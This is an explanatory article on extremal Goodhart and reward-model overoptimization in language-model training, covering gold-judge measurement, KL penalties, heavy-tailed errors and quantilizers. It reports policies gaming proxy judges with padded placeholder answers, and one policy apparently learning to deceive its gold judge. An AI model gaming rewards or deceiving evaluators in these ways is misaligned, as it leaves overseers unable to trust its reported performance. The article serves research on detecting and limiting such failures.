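# Extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency: how a fitted proxy fails beyond the range it was fitted on

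## What model insufficiency is and how to recognize it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The problem arises wherever people cannot measure what they want and settle for something they can measure. For example, a university that wants good scientists may count citations (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024). A company that wants a helpful chatbot may train a reward model to predict which responses people would prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on those predictions.

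The goal, G, is what a person wants, and the proxy, M, is a measurable stand-in for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats optimization as selecting, from many possible cases, those whose proxy value passes a threshold. Raising the threshold means optimizing harder. The paper builds on Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which separates four ways a proxy can fail under this pressure. In one of them, extremal Goodhart, the cases with an extreme proxy value differ from the ordinary cases in which people saw the proxy and goal correlate. The 2018 paper divides extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency and regime change.

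### The definition and a worked example

Model insufficiency occurs when a learned relation between proxy and goal is nearly right over some range of ordinary cases, the fitted range, but selection moves toward cases outside that range, where the relation fails. Manheim and Garrabrant say the relation is only nearly right because whoever built the proxy had too few observations or preferred a simpler measure to a more accurate one. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, later defined model insufficiency as the case where the approximate model "omits factors which dominate the system's behavior after optimization". When Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) discuss extremal Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they have in mind cases such as a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer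 is better, and so rates ever longer answers ever higher.

The 2018 paper gives the formula M = G + G′, but Manheim and Garrabrant do not define G′. The reading that best fits their definition of model insufficiency is that G′ is the model's error, which stays small throughout the fitted range and can become very large outside it. G′ is probably not the derivative of G, although a prime often marks one, because the slope of the goal need not be small in the fitted range. On this reading, G′ is systematic, so identical cases have the same G′ and collecting more of them does not average it away.

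Their illustration is a polynomial with its higher-order terms dropped. Near zero, the higher powers of x contribute little, so a model without them is almost as accurate. Far from zero, the highest power outweighs all the other terms.

Suppose the goal is G(x) = x − 0.05x², where x could be the amount of fertilizer on a plot and G the change in the crop's value. Someone observes G without noise at points spread evenly from 0 to 2 and fits a straight line by least squares. The best straight-line approximation to x² on that interval is 2x − 0.667, and substituting this into G gives the proxy M = 0.9x + 0.033. The line is never off by more than 0.033 in the fitted range, and its R², the share of the variation in G that it accounts for, is above 0.999.

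| x | Goal G | Proxy M | Error G′ = M − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 4.53 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.03 | 4.03 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 18.03 | 18.03 |
| 30 | −15.00 | 27.03 | 42.03 |

The proxy's values become inaccurate well before its ranking does. At x = 10 the line overstates the goal by 80 percent, but the goal has risen with x up to that point, so someone who used the line only to choose between cases would have chosen correctly every time. The goal peaks there at 5, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. Suppose the available cases lie evenly between 0 and 30. A case picked at random then has an average goal value of 0, while the cases that pass a proxy threshold of 18.03 average about −6.7, even though the proxy has an R² of 0.999.

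The problem doesn't show up in R², which measures fit only within the fitted range. The pattern of the errors is a little more informative. They are positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, which indicates a missing term. Without noise, this bend is visible in a plot of the errors. But if each observation has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error on the x² coefficient with 100 observations is about 0.034, while the true value is −0.05. A careful analyst could not distinguish that coefficient from zero and would have good reason to keep the line. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes roughly 4,500 observations, and even then the predicted goal at x = 20 is uncertain by about 1.8 either way. The two causes in the definition therefore tend to occur together, because scarce data makes the simple measure look like the sensible choice.

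### Underfitting and overfitting

Garrabrant's 2017 post counts many failures from overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its data too closely, as special cases of extremal Goodhart. The 2018 paper names underfitting, where a model is too simple to fit the real pattern. Both diagnoses can come from the same example, even though they seem opposite.

The straight line underfits because it cannot bend, and more data would not help an analyst who kept using a line. An analyst who allows for the bend but has only three observations, at x = 0, 1 and 2, can overfit instead. The true values are 0, 0.95 and 1.80. If an error of 0.1 makes the middle measurement 0.85, the only parabola through all three points is M = 0.8x + 0.05x². It fits the data perfectly but curves upward, while the true values curve downward. At x = 20, where the goal is 0 and the straight line gives 18.03, the parabola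 gives 36.

In both cases the proxy is close to the goal between 0 and 2 and badly wrong at 20. A preference for simple measures leads to the line, and a shortage of observations leads to the parabola if the analyst keeps a term that the data cannot determine. A flexible model therefore does not prevent this failure by itself. This is one reason Garrabrant lists regularization (a penalty on complexity in fitting) among the remedies for extremal Goodhart, along with quantilization (choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best).

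### How noise differs from a missing term

Regressional Goodhart is the most common form of Goodhart's law and the easiest to confuse with model insufficiency. It occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high proxy value then also selects for positive noise, so the goal tends to be lower than the proxy. In Garrabrant's basketball example, height helps a player, but the best player is only 6′3″ (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good.

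With well-behaved noise, this only leaves the goal short of the proxy. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normal with mean 0, and have variances 1 and ε². The expected goal at a proxy value of M is then M/(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.5, the expected goal is 4 at a proxy value of 5, and 8 at a proxy value of 10. The shortfall grows, but the higher proxy value remains the better bet however far the selection goes. In the fertilizer example, by contrast, moving from a proxy value of 9 to one of 18 loses everything. Garrabrant likewise notes that in simple examples with jointly normal variables, extremal Goodhart disappears while regressional Goodhart remains, and that someone who faces only the regressional kind should still take the option with the highest proxy value.

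El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how strongly a proxy with normally distributed noise correlates with the goal among only the top fraction α of cases by proxy value. The correlation falls slowly to zero as α shrinks, and it stays useful as long as α is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.98 over all cases (ε = 0.2), that threshold is about one case in 270,000.

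This contrast can fail when the noise has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that if the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the correlation among the top cases turns negative. Further selection then does harm even though the proxy omits no systematic term. A goal that falls as the proxy rises is therefore strong evidence against ordinary noise, but it does not prove model insufficiency. A second measurement with independent error helps to tell noise from model insufficiency, because a score that was high through luck will usually drop, while the straight line gives 18.03 at x = 20 every time.

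In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the difference between regressional and extremal error to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional error occurs among cases like those already observed, while extremal error occurs beyond them. They describe the extremal failure as a sharp change in behavior that may not show up under weak optimization. This description suits regime change better than model insufficiency. The parabola's slope changes at a constant rate, so there is no sharp change at x = 10.

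The causal and adversarial forms are easier to tell apart from model insufficiency, because both can happen at ordinary proxy values as well as far from the data. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own aims exploits the proxy, like an aspiring professional player who lies about their height.

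### Regime change, and why it can look the same

In regime change, the true relation between proxy and goal itself changes in the extreme region. Manheim and Garrabrant take their examples from wind. A gauge in wind beyond its design tolerance no longer responds as it did in ordinary weather, and even the most thorough study of light winds would not reveal the speed at which it breaks. Similarly, relations that hold for wind near the ground stop holding above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where friction with the surface shapes the flow.

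This suggests a test for telling model insufficiency from regime change. A failure is model insufficiency if enough data from inside the fitted range, together with a model rich enough to use it, would have predicted the failure. If no amount of such data would have done so, it is regime change. The fertilizer example is model insufficiency by this test, because three noiseless observations determine a parabola, and the parabola gives the right answer at 10, 20 and 30.

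But the test works only in principle, because applying it requires knowing what happens outside the fitted range. On a second plot, the goal might follow the same curve up to x = 5, after which the fertilizer poisons the soil and the goal drops by an additional 3 for every further unit of x. Between 0 and 2 the two plots yield identical data, so the same line fits both, with the same R² and the same bend in the errors. Replacing the line with a parabola solves the problem on the first plot, but on the second the parabola still predicts a goal of 5 at x = 10, where the true value is −10.

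The two plots differ in whether the curve continues as it began, which observations between 0 and 2 cannot show. Evidence that it does has to come from knowledge of the mechanism (what fertilizer does to soil) or from observations further out. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim regards extremal failures as avoidable mistakes, and for this reason he also advises checking externally before moving out of sample. Someone who sees a good fit and no trouble inside the range should treat both forms as possible.

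### Sugar and the tallest man

Garrabrant gave two examples of extremal Goodhart before the division into two forms existed, and sorting them shows how much depends on the description.

The first example is the human taste for sugar. Sugar was scarce where humans evolved, and it went along with nutrition and survival. According to *The Human Sweet Tooth*, sweetness signaled both calories and safety, since sweet things are rarely poisonous. Where refined sugar is plentiful, the same preference leads to overeating, obesity and diabetes, as *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes. If we consider only the quantity of sugar, this is a nearly pure case of model insufficiency. The benefit of sugar rises, levels off and turns into harm. Ancestral diets covered only the rising part, and evolution produced a liking with no upper limit, the counterpart of the straight line. Replying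 to Garrabrant, the commenter Elizabeth also described an open-ended preference on a curve that eventually turns negative, but as an objection, arguing that sugar had been an accurate proxy for calories and that nobody had hacked the signal. This counts against calling the case a corrupted proxy, but not against calling it model insufficiency, which requires only that the proxy was accurate where people observed it.

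The case can also be described as regime change. Ancestral sugar came mostly in fruit and honey, and refining strips away the rest of the food. No amount of data on fruit eaters would show what happens to people who get their sugar without the fruit, so the case meets the test above for regime change. People on the modern diet eat too much sugar and also eat it in a new form, so the label depends on which of these someone blames for the harm. Blaming the quantity seems closer to what Garrabrant wrote, since he stresses that the ancestral environment had less sugar and that people now have far too much.

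The other example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, at 2.72 m. Height correlates with basketball ability, but Wadlow would have struggled to play at all. Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow* attributes his height to an overgrown pituitary gland, which releases too much growth hormone. He walked with leg braces and died at 22 from an infected blister caused by a badly fitted brace. Regime change looks like the better label here, because Wadlow's height had a different cause from that of tall players, and measurements of healthy people contain no information about the disorder. But part of his trouble was mechanical, and that part is model insufficiency. Body weight grows roughly with the cube of height and the cross-section of bone only with the square, so the strain on the legs increases with height in everyone. The effect is small enough to ignore among ordinary players,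 but a model that ignores it will fail for any giant, healthy or not.

The classification also depends on which variables the model includes. If height is the only variable, Wadlow belongs to a different population from the players who supplied the data. If the model also includes growth hormone, he may be an extreme case on a scale where everyone else varies a little, and a large enough sample of ordinary people might in principle have revealed the trend.

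## Measuring where the proxy stops tracking the goal

Data from inside the fitted range cannot show where a proxy fails, so the evidence has to come from outside that range. This evidence is fairly easy to get for language models, because optimizing against the proxy produces unusual outputs that a better judge can then score.

### Scoring the same outputs with two judges

The procedure requires a policy (the model being trained), a proxy that supplies its reward during training, and a stronger judge that plays no part in training. The stronger judge's score, called the gold reward, stands in for the goal. At regular intervals during training, the evaluator collects the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts and scores them with both the proxy and the stronger judge. Usually both scores rise at first. If the gold reward then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the policy is overoptimized,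 and the peak of the gold reward marks where overoptimization began.

Cost is the usual reason for not training on the better judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a gold judge that cost about 20 times as much as the proxy judge, so they ran it only every 20 training steps. They compared the directions of the two reward curves and ignored the size of the gap between them. A judge that is always too strict or too lenient shifts its whole curve by a constant, which cannot make the gold reward fall while the proxy reward rises. They acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could still produce a false downturn.

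On tasks with known answers, an answer key can replace the gold judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracked how often a judge accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems every 10 training steps. It measured the rise from step 0 so that errors the judge made before training did not count as exploitation.

The peak is partly luck because it is the highest of 30 noisy gold scores. This is regressional Goodhart again, so it is worth rescoring the chosen version of the policy on fresh prompts.

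### The rise and fall of the gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the founding experiment. Human judgments for every measurement would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

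They then optimized a policy against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates to the policy make high-scoring answers more likely. They measured how far each method had moved the policy by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. KL divergence, measured here in nats, is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. For best-of-n, it is calculated from n as log n − (n − 1)/n.

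With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fitted the gain in gold reward, R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the initial climb and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it successfully predicted the later results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

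The best-of-n gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (α/2β is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although a caption in the paper labels it as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. The table gives an example with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
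|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Twelve samples give three quarters of the best possible gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only 7 percent of that gain. Stopping well short of the peak therefore sacrifices little. The flatness also makes it hard to see where the decline starts without many prompts.

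For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, or 7.4 times its KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance found with one method does not apply to the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

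These curves are averages, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's choice from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it was one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

### What causes the downturn

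Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the β term, which produces the downturn in gold reward, to extremal Goodhart. Ordinary noise would only make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, so they attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute this to optimization pushing answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, a reward model might learn to favor length without limit. They had seen the result in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

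As the reward models grew, β fell smoothly. In reinforcement learning a single α fit all sizes, so the improvement came entirely from the lower β. We would expect this if model insufficiency were the cause, because a larger model can represent more of the terms that a small one leaves out. Training on more comparisons also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment yielded no explicit law for the amount of data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, later saw a similar effect of size with judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy was badly overoptimized by the end.

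A fitted β measures how quickly a proxy gets worse but doesn't identify the cause, so all this is still an interpretation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote that they expect extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible, but they did not measure its share separately. Their argument against noise assumes that the noise is normal or tightly bounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that heavy-tailed noise can also make the goal fall, and a larger reward model might just make fewer huge errors.

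*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) provides somewhat more direct evidence. Direct alignment methods train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy still contains an implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Some runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, so evaluating only at the end of training would have missed the peak.

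They then checked how well answer length explained the implicit reward on new prompts. Length explained much more of the reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when a tight limit on KL divergence left the policy less room to change. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity extrapolates more strongly from simple features. This is close to the definition of model insufficiency, with length corresponding to the straight line. But the analysis is correlational, so it does not show that reliance on length caused the fall in quality. The policy still became overoptimized when they added a correction for length.

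### The same pattern with rubric rewards

Many developers now train models on rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to each prompt. A judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their weighted share of the total. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science prompts and tested it on separate benchmarks with different rubrics.

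On the medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent. On science prompts, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then the model's science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit. The proxy judge often accepted criteria that the gold judge rejected, and very rarely did the reverse.

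Yang and colleagues then tried removing a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion would no longer reliably raise the reward. The table gives gold scores in percent.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
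| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks on the medical benchmark and raised them slightly on science. Its main effect was to reduce the decline after the peak. The science score still fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points when none were dropped. Someone who stops training at the gold peak would gain little from dropout.

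The medical improvement may also be due to chance, since nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated one medical setting, a 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent late in training, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The science gain of 7 points at 8 billion parameters is more convincing, because it is larger and the smaller models also improved.

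In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the previous measurement, and calculated the share that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With a weak training judge on medical prompts, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent, so by the end most of the policy's apparent progress was false. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

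They also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the evaluator measures how likely the same policy is to write them without it. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score gave no sign that training should stop.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot certify a proxy

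The most common check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out from its training data. Those comparisons cover the same range of answers as the training data, so this accuracy, like R² in the fertilizer example, doesn't measure how well the model works beyond that range. Liu and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with the gold judge on such data did not predict how policies trained against it would perform. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores directly reached 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring reached 85.9. Policies trained against the larger judge lost gold reward, while those trained against the smaller one kept gaining it. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues likewise found no clear relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the policy.

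*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves a strong version of this for repairs to a proxy, such as a correction that stops a reward model from favoring long answers. No score computed on the old answers can certify that the repair worked, even if the evaluator knows every answer's true reward. The proof holds fixed everything a benchmark could measure on those answers and varies only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, training on a repaired proxy with the same benchmark scores can bring a real improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a new bias with no improvement, or a plain loss.

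The theorem covers edits to a proxy. For an unedited proxy, Lamparth and colleagues cite a related result by Fluri and colleagues, that a small average error in the reward model does not generally guarantee a good policy.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model with a length penalty, which subtracted points for each token (a word or piece of a word). They did four runs at each penalty strength. At the strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write out the answer, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

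Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. The loss of accuracy is better supported than that explanation, because confidence rose only slightly and shorter answers might be less accurate for other reasons. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the change.

The remedy is to score the optimized policy's outputs. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that outputs from policies optimized against the old and the repaired proxy are enough to tell the four cases apart, provided the evaluator knows the true reward and tracks the right features. An evaluator can get these outputs from a best-of-n run or a short training run, preferably from two different starting policies. Lamparth and colleagues advise measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear),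 including the features that the repair did not target. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

### When the gold judge is wrong

The gold judge is itself a proxy, and optimization can carry the policy beyond the range where that judge is reliable, so a rising gold reward is weaker evidence than a falling one. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained against reasoning judges appeared to avoid overoptimization, but reading the outputs showed that a policy had learned to deceive the gold judge. Its outputs also scored well with a different judge on a public benchmark. The reasoning judges had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and judges trained without it produced the usual rise and fall in gold reward. This probably means that a gold judge closely related to the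 proxy will miss the same flaws.

A shared rubric can cause the same problem even when the judges are unrelated. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical prompts with a strong judge, then asked their panel of three models from different companies to compare it with the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The better judge had corrected mistakes in applying the rubric, but it could not make up for what the rubric left out. The stopping signal that needs no judge has the same limitation, because it tracks scores on that rubric.

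A second evaluation that does not share the proxy's criteria therefore helps, as does having people read a sample of outputs at each check, especially when both scores look good. If an answer key exists, it is a better second evaluation than another model.

Even a correct gold measure can miss a failure if it is too coarse. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a particular drawer, using a reward model that scored camera images. The simulator recorded the true outcomes. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. The reward model had looked accurate beforehand because it ranked a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, it did so only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

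Counting each kind of failure separately reveals the problem, and Luo and colleagues found a way to do this before training. They ran the initial policy, sorted its attempts by outcome, and compared the average reward for wrong-object attempts with the average for the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object attempts scored higher, Luo and colleagues expected training to make such attempts more common. This prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they had made it in advance. The check takes a few hundred attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, but it covers only failures that the evaluator has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces. Training can create new behavior, so the check has to be repeated on the policy's outputs during training.

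## Limiting how far the optimization goes

Someone who cannot repair a proxy can still limit how far the optimizer moves from the cases where the proxy works. The available limits restrict the policy's average distance from its starting point, the probability of each answer, or how unfamiliar a single answer can look.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

Early stopping means keeping the version of the policy with the highest gold reward. It requires a gold judge, offers no guarantee beyond what that judge can detect, and has to be redone for each reward model and training method.

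A KL penalty can limit optimization without a gold judge during training. The developer subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward, equal to λ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Moving further from the reference policy then helps only if it raises the proxy reward by more than it raises the penalty, so training settles at a distance that depends on λ. Choosing λ well usually still requires a gold measure.

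*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, and a larger penalty made the policy settle sooner. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

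KL divergence is also an average over the policy's answers, so it can stay small even when a rare, extreme answer becomes far more likely. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a billion times. A policy that gives it 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has made it ten million times as likely. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2 sampling. If the proxy wrongly scores that answer at 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by 10.

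### When the error has a heavy tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy can fail to limit the proxy reward. This happens when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit exceeds the target.

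The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above t from p to c/t. Since these rewards all exceed t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(c/(tp)). For a gain of 10 and a power-law tail with p = 1/t³, this is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, which counts as light, the same gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

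If the proxy's error has a heavy tail and the goal has a light tail, the improvement on the goal approaches zero as the divergence does. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think this failure is likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence near a fixed target. Once the divergence reaches that target, making the policy's rare errors more extreme can be the way to gain more proxy reward with the least added divergence.

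They also examined two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia-based model's rewards looked light-tailed on random text. Starling's looked light-tailed on a chatbot's text but were ambiguous on random text. A direct search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous, since using the best result 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail.

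However, a light-tailed error does not guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the goal rise indefinitely. The gold reward still fell in the earlier experiments, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the goal. Model insufficiency produces this dependence. In the fertilizer example, the error is largest where the goal is lowest, even though every value is bounded.

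Capping the proxy reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a method that limits how much more likely any single action can become (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the actions in a reference distribution by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference level, however the harm is distributed across actions.

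With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's answers does serious damage. Even if all the damaging answers rank in the top 1 percent, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's answers will. But if one in 100 of the reference policy's answers does serious damage, the guarantee gives no protection, because every answer in the top 1 percent could be damaging.

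Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because taking n draws instead of one makes any answer at most n times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore also multiplies expected harm by at most 100. The quantilizer's advantage is that it achieves the highest expected proxy value possible under that limit.

The method requires a reference distribution that is already acceptable. In the fertilizer example, suppose the reference distribution is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks amounts between 1.8 and 2, and the average goal rises from 0.93 to 1.72. If the reference distribution instead runs from 0 to 30, the same quantilizer picks amounts between 27 and 30, and the average goal drops from 0 to about −12.

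Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If harm comes only from a particular pair of actions, two separate choices at q = 0.01 can make that pair 10,000 times as likely. Ranking complete plans or answers limits the factor to 100.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) points out that the part of the goal the proxy omits must also have an upper limit. Otherwise, large omitted benefits in some reference actions could offset large omitted harms in the ones the quantilizer selects, so the reference average would look acceptable.

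Carey tested quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simple control tasks and games. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents trained directly on the proxy. But they clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in one, a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Much of the benefit over direct optimization may therefore have come from imitating people, rather than from selecting the highest-scoring demonstrations.

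### A bound from the chi-squared divergence

The quantilizer's guarantee is based on the worst case for every selected action. We can get a tighter bound if we know how much the proxy's error varies under the reference policy.

Let Q be the reference policy's distribution of answers, P the optimized policy's distribution, and e = M − G the proxy's error. The ratio w = P/Q is how many times as likely each answer is under P as under Q, and ē is the average error under Q.

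1. The shift in expected error is E_P[e] − E_Q[e] = E_Q[(w − 1)(e − ē)]. Subtracting ē changes nothing because w − 1 averages to zero under Q.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of E_Q[(w − 1)²] × E_Q[(e − ē)²].
3. The first factor is the chi-squared divergence of P from Q, and the second is the variance of the error.

The shift is therefore at most √(χ² × Var(e)). If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the divergence is 25, the shift is at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the average proxy value has then risen by 0.8, the average goal value must have risen by at least 0.3. Best-of-n sampling has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when no scores tie, so a divergence of 25 corresponds to about 51 samples.

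An evaluator can estimate the error variance by scoring the reference policy's answers with both the proxy and a gold judge. As noted earlier, such data cannot show where the proxy fails, but the bound still limits how much weight the policy can put on the failure. The divergence is infinite if the policy produces any answer that the reference policy never would.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of a rare answer much more than KL divergence does. The policy that raised a one-in-a-billion answer to 1 percent has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Limiting chi-squared divergence to 25 would keep that answer's probability below 0.02 percent.

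The bound's weak point is the variance estimate. An error of 100,000 that occurs once in a billion answers adds 10 to the variance and raises the bound from 0.5 to about 16, but an ordinary sample would almost certainly miss it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a closely related inequality. They define a proxy by its correlation r with the goal under a base policy, which plays the part of the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the goal lower than the base policy did. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

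goal gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

At a divergence of 25, a proxy with r = 0.98 has to rise by about 1 standard deviation before an improvement in the goal is certain. A proxy with r = 0.6 has to rise by 4, and no policy at that divergence can raise it by more than 5. We can use the inequality to confirm that a policy improves the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

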